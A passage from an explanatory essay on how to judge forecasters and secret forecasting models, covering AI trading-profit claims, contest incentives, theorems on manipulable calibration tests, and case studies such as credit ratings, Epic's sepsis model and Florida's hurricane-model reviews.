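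A simpler test is to see whether the winner can do it again. The lucky newsletter writer has only one chance in 32 of getting the next five weeks right. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters passed this kind of test by keeping their lead in the second year. In *Whether Is Not When*, 22.5% of the accounts that stood out in the first half of the data stood out again in the second, compared with 9% of the others. That suggests some real skill, though most of the accounts that stood out at first didn't do so again. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues also found that monthly results on Polymarket persist modestly, but warn that this may come from how the sample was selected.

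### What do large trading profits show?

Companies that build AI forecasters often point to the money they have made. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 blog post, reports claims that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and that another's company was beating the stock market by 25%. The post's author believes both claims, partly because he had expected AI to reach this level at about this time.

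Luck is a poor explanation for the first claim if the story is complete. Gamblers who bet at fair odds break even on average, so a large group who start with $35 each will still average $35 at the end. If more than one in 57,000 of them reached $2 million, the average would be higher. So no betting strategy gives a gambler without an edge more than a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, and trading fees lower that chance.

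The claim doesn't require exceptional foresight either. MacKay explains Kelly betting, a rule for choosing the stake that makes money grow fastest. Under this rule, someone who knows that an even-money bet has a 55% chance of winning stakes 10% of their money each time. About 2,200 such bets would typically turn $35 into $2 million, and an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

But the one-in-57,000 chance applies to a single account chosen in advance. A founder who ran a thousand bots with $35 each would have a one-in-57 chance that at least one succeeded. Founders whose bots lost everything are also less likely to speak about them at conferences. Jia and Sun counted 1.54 million Polymarket wallets with measurable results in 2026. If every owner had gambled $35 in this way, about 27 would have become millionaires by luck.

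The stock market claim is much weaker evidence, because the post doesn't give the period or the risk. If the portfolio's returns typically vary by 20 percentage points a year, luck alone would put it 25 points ahead about one year in ten.

Even a real trading edge may not come from good forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that profit also depends on timing, the size of the bets and appetite for risk. They cite an experiment in which six language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%, so the choice of market seems to have mattered a great deal. Akey and colleagues found that successful Polymarket traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them, a skill that won't help the manager decide about her tankers.

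For the founder's report to be informative, the manager would need to know:

- how many accounts and bots the company ran, including the ones it closed, and how much money it put into each;
- how many unrelated events the profit came from, and how much is left without the five biggest wins;
- whether the AI made money by predicting outcomes, or by reacting quickly to news and exploiting price differences between markets;
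- what probability it gave before each bet and what the market price was, so that she can compare Brier scores;
- how it has done since the founder first made the claim.

The founder said the AI could not repeat the feat, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

The same company's AI came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with about fifty questions, but was in 40th place partway through the summer one. This doesn't show that it got worse, because by the arithmetic above, fifty questions can reliably reveal only Brier gaps of about 0.06 or more, and the gaps between good forecasters are usually far smaller. Long leaderboards such as ForecastBench's also have the newsletter problem, since the more systems take part, the luckier the top one is likely to be.

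### Contests that reward only first place

Contests can also make forecasts worse. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict one event and the better score wins the prize. One believes the chance is 80% and knows that the other will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance, but if she says 95%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The Brier score is proper, so honesty would maximize her expected score, but the prize gives her a reason to maximize her chance of winning instead.

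When a contest has many questions, the best bold bet is on something that affects all of them. Paleka and colleagues use the 2024 US presidential election as an example. Suppose a contest that autumn asks 100 questions about 2025, and each event has an 80% chance if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does. The election is a toss-up, so an honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a party and answers 80% to every question, scoring about 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. The gambler's average of 0.34 is much worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25, but the gambler wins the contest half the time, and if other gamblers pick the other party, the honest forecaster never wins.

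The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data-science company Kaggle, said he had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had the same incentive to gamble, because only the top scorers became superforecasters, but those who gambled would probably have dropped in the rankings in the second year.

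Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organiser then adds 1/*n* times the forecaster's score minus the others' average score, with the subtraction done first. Each score is 1 minus the Brier score. A forecaster's report affects only her own score, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. In the two-person example, she expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

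The drawback is that the prize is almost a coin toss. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But with a Brier gap of 0.02 between two forecasters, the better one needs about 1,770 questions to have an 80% chance of winning, compared with about 40 if both were honest and the prize went to the better score.

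The guarantees for this second version also require unrelated questions, so it doesn't fully solve the election problem. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that any one election affects only one period. An organiser who can afford it could also drop the single prize and pay every forecaster in proportion to their score.

### Records that no length can save

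Some records are no use however long they are.

- Vague claims can't be scored.
- Missing forecasts can turn a bad record into a good one. Someone who says 80% on a hundred toss-ups scores 0.34, but deleting half of the misses improves that to 0.24, which is better than saying 50% every time. The contest that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed makes forecasters lodge a coded copy of each forecast in a public ledger before the deadline, so nobody can change it later. But anyone can take part, so a developer could still enter many agents and advertise only the best.
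- Forecasters who choose their own questions can choose easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by comparing each forecast with the average score on the same question, which works only if enough other people answered it.
- Without a baseline, a good score is no evidence of skill. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses an uninformed judge who gives every possible answer the same probability. That is a very low bar.

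The firm could fix all four by writing precise questions, letting someone else choose them, filing every forecast in advance and recording the market price beside each one. If it started today with one question a week, the manager would have her 440 answers in about eight years, provided the firm didn't change its model before then.

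## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

Suppose the risk-analysis firm files all 440 forecasts, misses included, but its staff know nothing about shipping or politics and care only about passing the manager's test. Luck alone would rarely get them through a well-designed test. But economists and statisticians have found that a clever strategy would get them through a large class of tests, those that judge one forecaster's record without comparing it to a rival's or a baseline.

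### Calibration without knowledge

The best-known test of this kind is calibration. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass it in the long run. If she says 70% only on days when the chance of rain is 70%, it will rain on about 70% of those days. So if a long record is badly calibrated, the forecaster did not know the probabilities.

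A well-calibrated record doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that someone with no such knowledge can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Saying 50% every day works only if it rains on half the days, but their method works on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, even one chosen by an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journal editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

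To pass the test, the forecaster has to randomise. If she follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever her forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It then rains every time she says 30% and never when she says 60%, so she is always at least 50 percentage points off. He can't do this if her forecast depends on a roll of the dice that he hasn't seen.

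Hart proves that a suitable way of randomising exists by treating forecasting as a game against this opponent, the "rainmaker".

1. Suppose the rainmaker had to reveal his strategy, including any dice he uses. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%.
2. On days when she says 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck should shift the frequency by no more than another 5 points, so she is within 10 points of being right. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy he could reveal.
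3. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to two-player games with finitely many strategies when both players may randomise. It implies that if she has a good reply to each revealed strategy, she also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, with nothing revealed.

The last step is valid here because the game is finite and the players can randomise. The same reasoning would normally be a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children.

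Hart's proof doesn't say what the strategy is, but *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) includes a simple procedure for yes-or-no events. In outline, the forecaster keeps a tally of her errors for each number she uses, and needs no other information about the weather. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when she said 50%. She chooses between 40% and 50% with a coin weighted towards the number with the smaller error. Rain would improve her record at 50% but worsen it at 40%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The rainmaker doesn't know which number she will say, so on average the two effects nearly cancel, and he can't make her errors grow large.

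Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*. So 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points (about 760 by a more careful calculation), and 8,000 days for 5 points. At one question a week, 1,000 questions would take 19 years. But this guarantee holds even against an opponent who is trying to make the forecaster fail. Without such an opponent, a charlatan would probably need much less time.

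### Every test that looks only at the record

The tester could make her test stricter by also checking calibration on subsets of days. Suppose the weather keeps repeating two dry days and two wet ones. Someone who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days taken separately. But if the tester looks only at days that follow two dry ones, she will find that it always rained. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of this research, describes a theorem that a charlatan can still eventually be calibrated on every subset of days that a computer program could pick out from the past weather, all at the same time.

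Calibration tests belong to a larger family, the record-only tests. The general result about them needs three definitions.

- A record-only test is a rule that takes the forecasts *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and the outcomes *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ and returns "pass" or "fail".
- It reliably passes a true expert if, whatever process produces the outcomes, someone who states that process's true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is small, say 5%.
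- It is manipulable if some randomised way of forecasting passes with probability of about 1 − *ε* or more on every possible sequence of outcomes.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a record-only test reliably passes a true expert and gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, a forecaster who knows nothing can reliably pass it too. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to tests based on infinitely many forecasts. The extension has a technical condition, but any test that someone would use in practice meets it.

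In a one-day test, a forecaster who knows nothing is sure to pass if he says there is a 50% chance of rain. The tester can't fail him when it rains, because she would then also fail half of the true experts who correctly say 50%. For the same reason, she can't fail him when it stays dry.

On some sequences in a longer test, such as a month of unbroken rain, the tester can fail a forecaster who always says 50%, so the charlatan has to randomise his forecasts. Foster and Vohra's survey explains why he can always pass by doing so. If the rainmaker uses a lottery to choose among ways of producing the weather, that lottery is itself a way of producing the weather, and a true expert could know its odds. A lottery that made every forecaster fail would make this expert fail too, but the tester has promised to pass true experts.

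Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem of charlatans passing. If the tester picks at random from several tests that reliably pass true experts, the combination is another such test, and a charlatan who knows each test's odds of being picked can pass it. But he can't prepare for every possible record-only test, so it may still be worth applying a new test to an old record.

### A test that needs the whole theory

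Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, found a test that reliably passes a true expert and that a charlatan cannot be sure of passing. Before the first day, the forecaster must submit a complete theory, which gives the chance of rain after every possible history. The theory therefore includes forecasts for every course the weather could have taken, while a record includes only those for the weather that occurred.

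The tester first lists some reference sequences, such as "dry for ever" and "one wet day, then dry for ever". The list is infinite and includes a match for every possible opening stretch of weather. For each sequence, she works out a number of days such that, under the expert's theory, it would be surprising for the weather to follow the sequence for that long and then depart from it.

Suppose she sets the threshold for "dry for ever" at a probability of 1/4. If the theory gives every day a 50% chance of rain, a dry spell of at least two days is surprising enough. If it gives every day a 1% chance, the dry spell must last at least 138 days. The threshold for the next sequence is 1/8, then 1/16, and so on, so under the theory the chance of at least one surprising match is at most 1/2. She then repeats this with all the thresholds halved, then halved again, without end. The theory fails if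 the weather produces a surprising match in every round.

The theory gives failure a probability of zero, because that probability must be less than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A true expert is therefore certain to pass. But however a charlatan randomises among theories, he is certain to fail on some sequences, because almost all the theories he might draw give a long enough match a very low probability.

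Two forecasters can have identical records and still be treated differently. Suppose Ann and Ben both give a 50% chance of rain on each of the first two days, and the first day is dry and the second wet. If the second day had also been dry, Ann would have said that it would never rain again, while Ben would have kept saying 50%. The chance of a dry first day with rain at some later point is therefore 1/4 under Ann's theory, which meets the first bar, and 1/2 under Ben's, which doesn't. The tester can tell them apart only if she knows what each would have said after a second dry day.

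This gives a formal reason why access to a method can matter even when the record is complete. The tester needs to know what the method would forecast in hypothetical cases, but not how it works. The risk-analysis firm could keep its code secret and let an auditor run the model on invented histories. The diplomat could say what he would forecast for a few invented histories, but he couldn't write down a forecast for every possible one.

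The test is weak as a practical tool, and Olszewski and Sandroni say they are "not confidently advocating" it. They don't claim that a charlatan is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. For any finite list of processes that might produce the outcomes, a charlatan can make his chance of failing under each one as small as he likes. Olszewski and Sandroni also describe a version that can reject a theory after a finite number of days, but Foster and Vohra warn that exposing a charlatan this way can take an extremely long time.

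### Comparing forecasters with each other

A manager with two forecasters can compare them instead. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) does this with the likelihood ratio. The tester multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, then divides one product by the other. Suppose one forecaster says 80% for each of ten events, the other says 50%, and eight of the events happen. The first product is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 and the second is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, so the ratio is about seven to one in favour of the first forecaster. If they give the same forecasts for twenty events and sixteen happen, the ratio is about 47 to one.

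If one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, this test either identifies him or shows that the other's forecasts were close to his, in which case the choice hardly matters. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, show that a ranking based on the likelihood ratio is essentially the only one that meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the ranking must not depend on who the forecasters are. But the winner may still be wrong. If rain has a 50% chance every day, someone who always says 60% will beat someone who always says 10%.

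*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a stricter form of calibration that compares forecasters with each other. For example, the tester takes the days when one forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain and another gave 40%, and checks how often it rained. If the first is a true expert, it rained on about 70% of those days, so the second fails even if he is calibrated overall. A true expert passes whatever the others forecast, and a charlatan tested alongside one will usually fail, though "usually" has a technical meaning here that can't be converted into a probability.

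Comparing forecasters works only if at least one of them knows something. Olszewski and Sandroni later proved that when none of them knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test without coordinating. Comparison also fails if a forecaster can predict exactly what the rival will say. Foster and Vohra point out that if he knows the rival's method and how the tester will compare them, he again faces a known test, which he can manipulate.

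### Assuming more about the world

The impossibility theorem assumes that the tester knows nothing about the process behind the outcomes. Suppose instead she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, and the forecaster claims to know that chance. He must then give one number for the whole test, which a charlatan would have to guess.

Tests become much less effective if the forecaster is allowed to learn the rate as he goes. His early forecasts can then change from day to day, which makes it easier for a charlatan to cheat. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that a record-only test can screen out charlatans if it uses infinitely many outcomes, but that charlatans can still manipulate every finite test. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) proposes a test in which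 the expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. A charlatan can't pass this test, provided the process is one that people can learn from data. That assumption may be reasonable for equipment failures or rainfall, but it is hard to defend for wars.

Limits on computing power may also help stop a charlatan from passing. Foster and Vohra describe a test that is quick to run but that a charlatan could pass only if he could factor large numbers, a task so hard that common encryption systems have relied on its difficulty. Manipulating some tests may therefore take far more computation than running them. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test, although complexity alone doesn't show that anyone is cheating.

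### Contracts that charlatans refuse

A contract meant to screen out charlatans before the test can fail if the test is manipulable. Suppose the manager pays a $10,000 fee and charges a $100,000 penalty if the forecaster fails a test that true experts pass 95% of the time. A true expert can expect to keep at least $5,000. A charlatan who can manipulate the test can expect about the same, so he accepts the contract too.

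Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each of two experts according to how far their Brier score beats the other's, plus a small bonus. Someone who knows the true probabilities can't expect to do worse than the rival, so he accepts. A charlatan who plans for the worst case, in which the rival knows the truth, refuses. The scheme works with a single event, but only if charlatans are very pessimistic. Two charlatans who submit identical forecasts both collect the bonus.

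*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023; rewritten December 2026) defines expertise differently. Its expert may know no more than a charlatan at first, but knows where to look for more information. Under the paper's contract, the expert receives a fee, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. He can do his research after accepting the contract but before naming the outcome.

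Their example has two possible outcomes and two possible models of the world. To apply it to the strait, suppose the strait closes with probability 3/4 under one model and stays open with probability 3/4 under the other. The expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model with probability 3/4. A forecaster who thinks the two models equally likely gives each outcome a 1/2 chance, so without the study he incurs the penalty half the time.

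With the study, the expert names the outcome that the study suggests is less likely. He incurs the penalty if the study is right about the model but the less likely outcome happens, which has probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. He also incurs it if the study is wrong and the likelier outcome under the true model happens, which has probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The total is 3/8, so the study lowers his risk by 1/8.

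Suppose the study costs $5,000. The manager needs a penalty of more than $40,000, so that avoiding 1/8 of it is worth more than the cost of the study. She chooses a penalty of $80,000 and a fee of $38,000. The table shows each person's expected earnings, based on what he believes before any research.

| Chance he gives the likelier outcome | Charlatan | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$2,000 | $3,000, with the study |
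| 55% | $2,000 | $3,000, with the study |
| 60% | $6,000 | $6,000, without the study |
| 70% | $14,000 | $14,000, without the study |

Every expert accepts, but so does every charlatan except those who put the chance of closure between 47.5% and 52.5%. A charlatan with a strong opinion therefore accepts, even if the opinion has no basis.

Changing the fee or penalty can't fully solve this, because Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan. Whatever an expert believes, before or after research, a charlatan could believe too, so a contract that deterred charlatans with every possible belief would also deter experts. They also prove that if experts can't do any research, a contract that all of them accept won't deter any charlatans.

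The manager also needs some idea of what research costs. In this example, learning the correct model for certain would lower the risk of the penalty from 1/2 to 1/4, which is worth $20,000 to the expert. If that were the only research available and it cost $25,000, the expert wouldn't do it, and the contract would no longer separate him from a charlatan. The manager could raise the penalty, but no fixed penalty is large enough for every possible cost. The contract also assumes that experts don't mind risk, but few consultants would stake $80,000 on one event.

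### Does this matter for real forecasters?

These theorems are a good reason to ignore a firm whose only evidence is calibration. They matter much less to a manager who measures skill against a baseline, because they apply to tests that are guaranteed to pass every true expert, but her test has no such guarantee. If her baseline were a market price that always equaled the true probability, a true expert would agree with it every time, show no skill, and fail her test. She would lose nothing by rejecting him, since the market price is free. A charlatan would also have no strategy guaranteed to pass her test, because he would have to beat an accurate market.

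*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test with a similar trade-off. The tester starts with her own beliefs about the process and updates them as outcomes arrive. She believes the test is very likely to separate informed experts from uninformed ones, but it rejects informed experts when she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. They split the score into two parts:

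Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events happened when the forecaster gave that probability. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among questions that received the same forecast. The 50% forecaster and the 90-and-10 forecaster from the earlier example both have calibration scores of 0, so their Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.09 come entirely from refinement. A charlatan can always get the calibration score close to zero, but lowering the refinement score requires sorting events into likely and unlikely ones.

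A good Brier score can't prove that a forecaster knows the true probabilities. To prove that, the tester would need to know the best possible score, which depends on how predictable the events are. Foster and Vohra therefore consider proper scores, such as the Brier score, useful for comparing forecasters but not for validating one on its own.

Someone who knows nothing about the events can even beat an expert on the Brier score, if he sees the expert's forecasts first. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with how often events given that forecast have happened so far. If only 40% of the expert's "70%" events have happened, he says 40% whenever the expert says 70%. If that frequency continues, his average score on those questions will be better than the expert's by 0.3² = 0.09. The manager should therefore make competing forecasters submit at the same time. If the firm beats the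 market only by correcting a steady bias in market prices, its forecasts are useful, but she could make the same correction herself.

Forecasters probably rarely manipulate a calibration test on purpose, because doing so takes a long run of questions that resolve quickly and produces forecasts that may be no better than the past frequency of the event. Fund managers have more to gain, and Foster and Vohra note that some can look good for long periods by using derivatives to hide the risk of a large loss. Their steady profits are then weak evidence of skill, as is any other clean record on rare disasters.

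## How have secret commercial models been checked?

Like the shipping manager, governments, hospitals and investors have depended on models whose owners wouldn't let them look inside. In several cases, outsiders later found out how well the model worked, sometimes without seeing any code. How much they could learn depended mainly on how often the predicted events happened and on who paid for the check.

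### Bueno de Mesquita's political model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has used a computer model to forecast political decisions since the 1980s. According to a 2007 magazine profile on the website of the Hoover Institution, where he was a senior fellow, he had made more than 2,000 predictions, and his firm charged at least $50,000 for a project on two issues. The CIA and the Defense Department had hired him, and he kept his current company clients confidential.

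The model deals with one issue at a time and places the possible outcomes along a line. Experts supply three numbers for each country or person involved: the outcome it wants, how much power it has over the issue, and how much it cares. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reprints one of his examples, in which the European Community had to decide how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted four years. France, Italy and the UK wanted ten, and the other three countries wanted seven.

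The model treats negotiation as a series of contests between pairs of countries. Each country works out whether it would gain by challenging each of the others, which depends partly on who would take its side. A supporter's weight is its power multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. In the car example, the countries that wanted four years have a combined weight of 24.8, and those that wanted ten have 33.6. The countries that wanted seven are halfway between the two, so they favour neither side. If Germany challenges France, Germany's chance of winning is therefore 24.8/(24.8 + 33.6), or about 42%.

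One side gives in, moves part of the way or stays put, depending on what both sides expect to gain. The countries then start again from their new positions. The forecast is the position that would beat every other position in a weighted vote.

For the cars, Bueno de Mesquita's published forecast was a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate a little longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. A weighted average of the countries' starting positions gives 7.4 years, so the model beat this simple baseline on this question.

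He never published the code, which belongs to his former firm, but said he had published enough of the mathematics for anyone to build a similar model. Scholz and colleagues say he also hadn't described how he turns interviews with experts into numbers. This gap is serious because good forecasts could come from skilful interviewing as much as from the model.

The best-known evidence for the model is a test by the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, said the agency had tried it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and "found the model to be accurate 90 percent of the time." But *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) explains that in Feder's study, both the model and the experts who supplied its inputs pointed in the right direction 90% of the time. The model was more precise. It was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts.

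Only the 60% figure, not the 90%, is therefore evidence of skill beyond that of the experts. Outsiders can't easily rescore the test, because the CIA has declassified a sample of the questions but not the dates when it asked them.

Tetlock, who had found the average expert easy to beat, was not convinced by the 90% figure. He pointed out that a weather forecaster can do at least as well by predicting no rain in Phoenix, and that averaging several experts' forecasts also usually beats the individual experts. Kesten Green, another critic, concluded from Feder's figures that the model and the experts were equally good.

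Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the figures on precision, and that the questions were hard. They included what the Philippines would do about American military bases and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. His main defence was that hundreds of his forecasts had been published, or accepted for publication, in journals and books before the outcomes were known, so anyone could check them. In the most famous, from 1984, he predicted that Khamenei and Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, who had chosen someone else as his successor, and they did so in 1989.

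Publishing forecasts in advance is a good way to check a secret model, but someone still has to collect all the forecasts and compare them with a baseline. Bueno de Mesquita did this for parts of the evidence, using a newer model he introduced in 2009. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the scale.

| Test | Newer model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy scores of about 100 countries, 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 (no change since 1980) |
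| The same, 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| The same, 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |
| 9 European Union decisions | 8.9 | 11.8 (weighted average position) |
| 162 European Union decisions | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The results on democracy look good after 1990, but they come from a backtest. The model used only data from 1980, but its designer knew that the Cold War had ended and that many dictatorships had fallen, which could have influenced him unintentionally. Until 2001, the baseline also had the lower median error, a measure that is less sensitive to a few dramatic changes.

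On the larger set of 162 issues from the European decisions, the model no longer leads in average error. Bueno de Mesquita argues that most of these issues suit a more cooperative kind of model, and that the data lacked one of the inputs his model needs. He may be right, but a customer would have to know in advance which questions suit the model.

Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, tried to rebuild the older model from his publications. They found errors and contradictions between papers and had to fill several gaps with guesses. Their version roughly reproduced two of three published charts for the car example, with every country they could compare falling in the same quarter of the chart. The third matched only if he had mislabelled Luxembourg's chart as the Netherlands'.

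Their forecast after the first round was 8.4 years, close to the published 8.35. It was then 9.9 for four rounds, followed by 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. It didn't settle, whereas Bueno de Mesquita reported that his settled at 9.05. Someone who could choose the round after seeing the outcome would pick the seventh, at 8.8 years, and claim an almost perfect forecast.

The results also depended heavily on one arbitrary setting, the chance that a rival keeps its position if left alone. Bueno de Mesquita's papers set it at 100% in one place and 50% in others. Changing it moved Greece and Belgium to different quarters of the chart, which means the model predicted a different kind of bargain. When Scholz and colleagues tried an example from a 1997 paper, their results were very different from the published ones with either setting.

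Researchers who reconstructed a secret commercial model concluded that it was too early to adopt it. The faults they found may lie in their reconstruction rather than the original, but nobody can tell without the original code.

### Credit ratings of mortgage securities

Before 2008, investors relied on credit ratings to judge securities backed by American home loans. A rating is a kind of forecast, and the top grade, triple-A, means that the agency considers default extremely unlikely. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American investigation, reported in 2011 that the agency Moody's had given triple-A ratings to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and had later downgraded 83% of them.

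The banks that issued the securities, rather than the investors who needed accurate ratings, paid the agencies. An issuer could approach several agencies and hire the most generous, so an agency that was too strict risked losing business.

Credit rating agencies kept their methods only partly secret. They published their criteria and let issuers use some of their models, so an issuer could adjust a pool of loans until it just earned the rating it wanted.

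Suppose a method forecasts defaults in a pool of mortgages from the borrowers' average credit score. In one pool, every borrower has a score of 650, and 10% will default. In another, half the borrowers have a score of 550, and 25% of them will default, while the other half have a score of 750, and 3% of them will default. Both pools average 650, but 14% of the borrowers in the second will default. Michael Lewis describes bankers building pools like the second in *The Big Short* (2010).

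Rajan, Seru and Vig found a broader version of this problem in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. A statistical model fitted to earlier loans underestimated defaults more and more as lenders sold a larger share of their loans to investors. They argue that people's reliance on the model made it less accurate, because lenders kept collecting the facts that investors would see, such as credit scores, but stopped caring about things that only a loan officer would notice.

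It is hard to say how much of the disaster came from gaming, because the agencies also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with it. According to the inquiry, Moody's had no model designed for the combined risks of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) until late 2006, by which time it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 of the more complicated securities and found that a leading agency often departed from its own main model in ways that enlarged the triple-A portion. Investors who had read the published model would still not have known about these departures.

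Disclosure is therefore safest when it goes to someone who can't profit by exploiting the method, such as an auditor who inspects the model in confidence. Issuers then learn nothing new that would help them game the model. The shipping manager can worry less about this, because no government will decide whether to close a strait based on a risk-analysis firm's rating.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, also sold them a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company kept its details secret but told hospitals that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of ranking, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

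In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on records from 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model scored 0.63. At the alert level they tested, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. An alert raised the chance that a patient had sepsis only from about 7% to 12%, which gave doctors little reason to respond urgently.

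Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply to the old version and don't show how well the new one works.

Another Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, used data from before the overhaul and helps explain how such a model can look better than it is. Some of the model's inputs reflected what doctors had already done, such as ordering tests or drugs for a suspected infection. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness, the model did no better than chance. It had partly been predicting sepsis from the doctors' own suspicions, and such predictions are of little use to those doctors.

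Wong and colleagues could show that the model performed badly at their hospital without seeing its code, because they had 2,552 cases of sepsis in less than a year and the outcome of each was clear within days. Any large hospital could have done the same check before relying on the alerts. The manager can't do a similar check because too few straits have been closed.

### Florida's hurricane models

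Hurricane insurers have few severe storms from which to estimate their risk. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) lists 75 hurricane landfalls in Florida over 125 years, with none in 74 of those years. Only three were category 5, the strongest kind. If such storms strike at random, three in 125 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 14 years to one in 200.

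Individual regions have even less history. Northeast Florida had three landfalls in 125 years, none stronger than category 2, yet an insurer there has to charge for the risk of something worse. Because such disasters are so rare, an adequate track record would take centuries to build, and the buildings and perhaps the climate would change in that time.

Insurers estimate hurricane losses with simulation models, most of them from private companies such as Verisk and Moody's. A model generates many imaginary hurricanes, estimates the wind at each location, and converts it into damage and then into insured losses. The average yearly loss on a house helps determine its premium. Homeowners pay too much if the model overestimates losses, and insurers may go bankrupt if it underestimates them.

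In 1995 Florida's legislature set up a commission of experts to judge these models. The law says that reliable projections are needed to keep insurance rates "neither excessive nor inadequate". When insurers ask the state to approve their rates, they must use methods the commission has found accurate or reliable, and they can't adjust an accepted model to get a result they prefer.

#### Reviewing trade secrets

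Florida's open-government law required the commission to meet in public, and modelling companies refused to explain their trade secrets in front of competitors. They were willing to reveal everything if it stayed confidential and under their control. In 2005 the legislature exempted the trade secrets from the rules on public meetings and records, so the commission could inspect a model closely without publishing it.

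A review now has four main steps.

1. The company submits a public document that explains how its model meets each standard. The commission lists anything missing and any doubts about the science.
2. A team of outside experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing visits the company. They examine data and code, question the people responsible for each part of the model, and watch it run.
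3. The team reports whether the model meets the standards. The company can remove trade secrets from the report, and the team notes any disagreement among its members.
4. The commission discusses the secrets in a closed meeting, then votes on the model in public.

The team controls the tests and watches the results come out, so the company can't recalibrate the model to produce the answers it wants. State staff choose the experts and the state pays them, whereas issuers paid the credit agencies that rated them.

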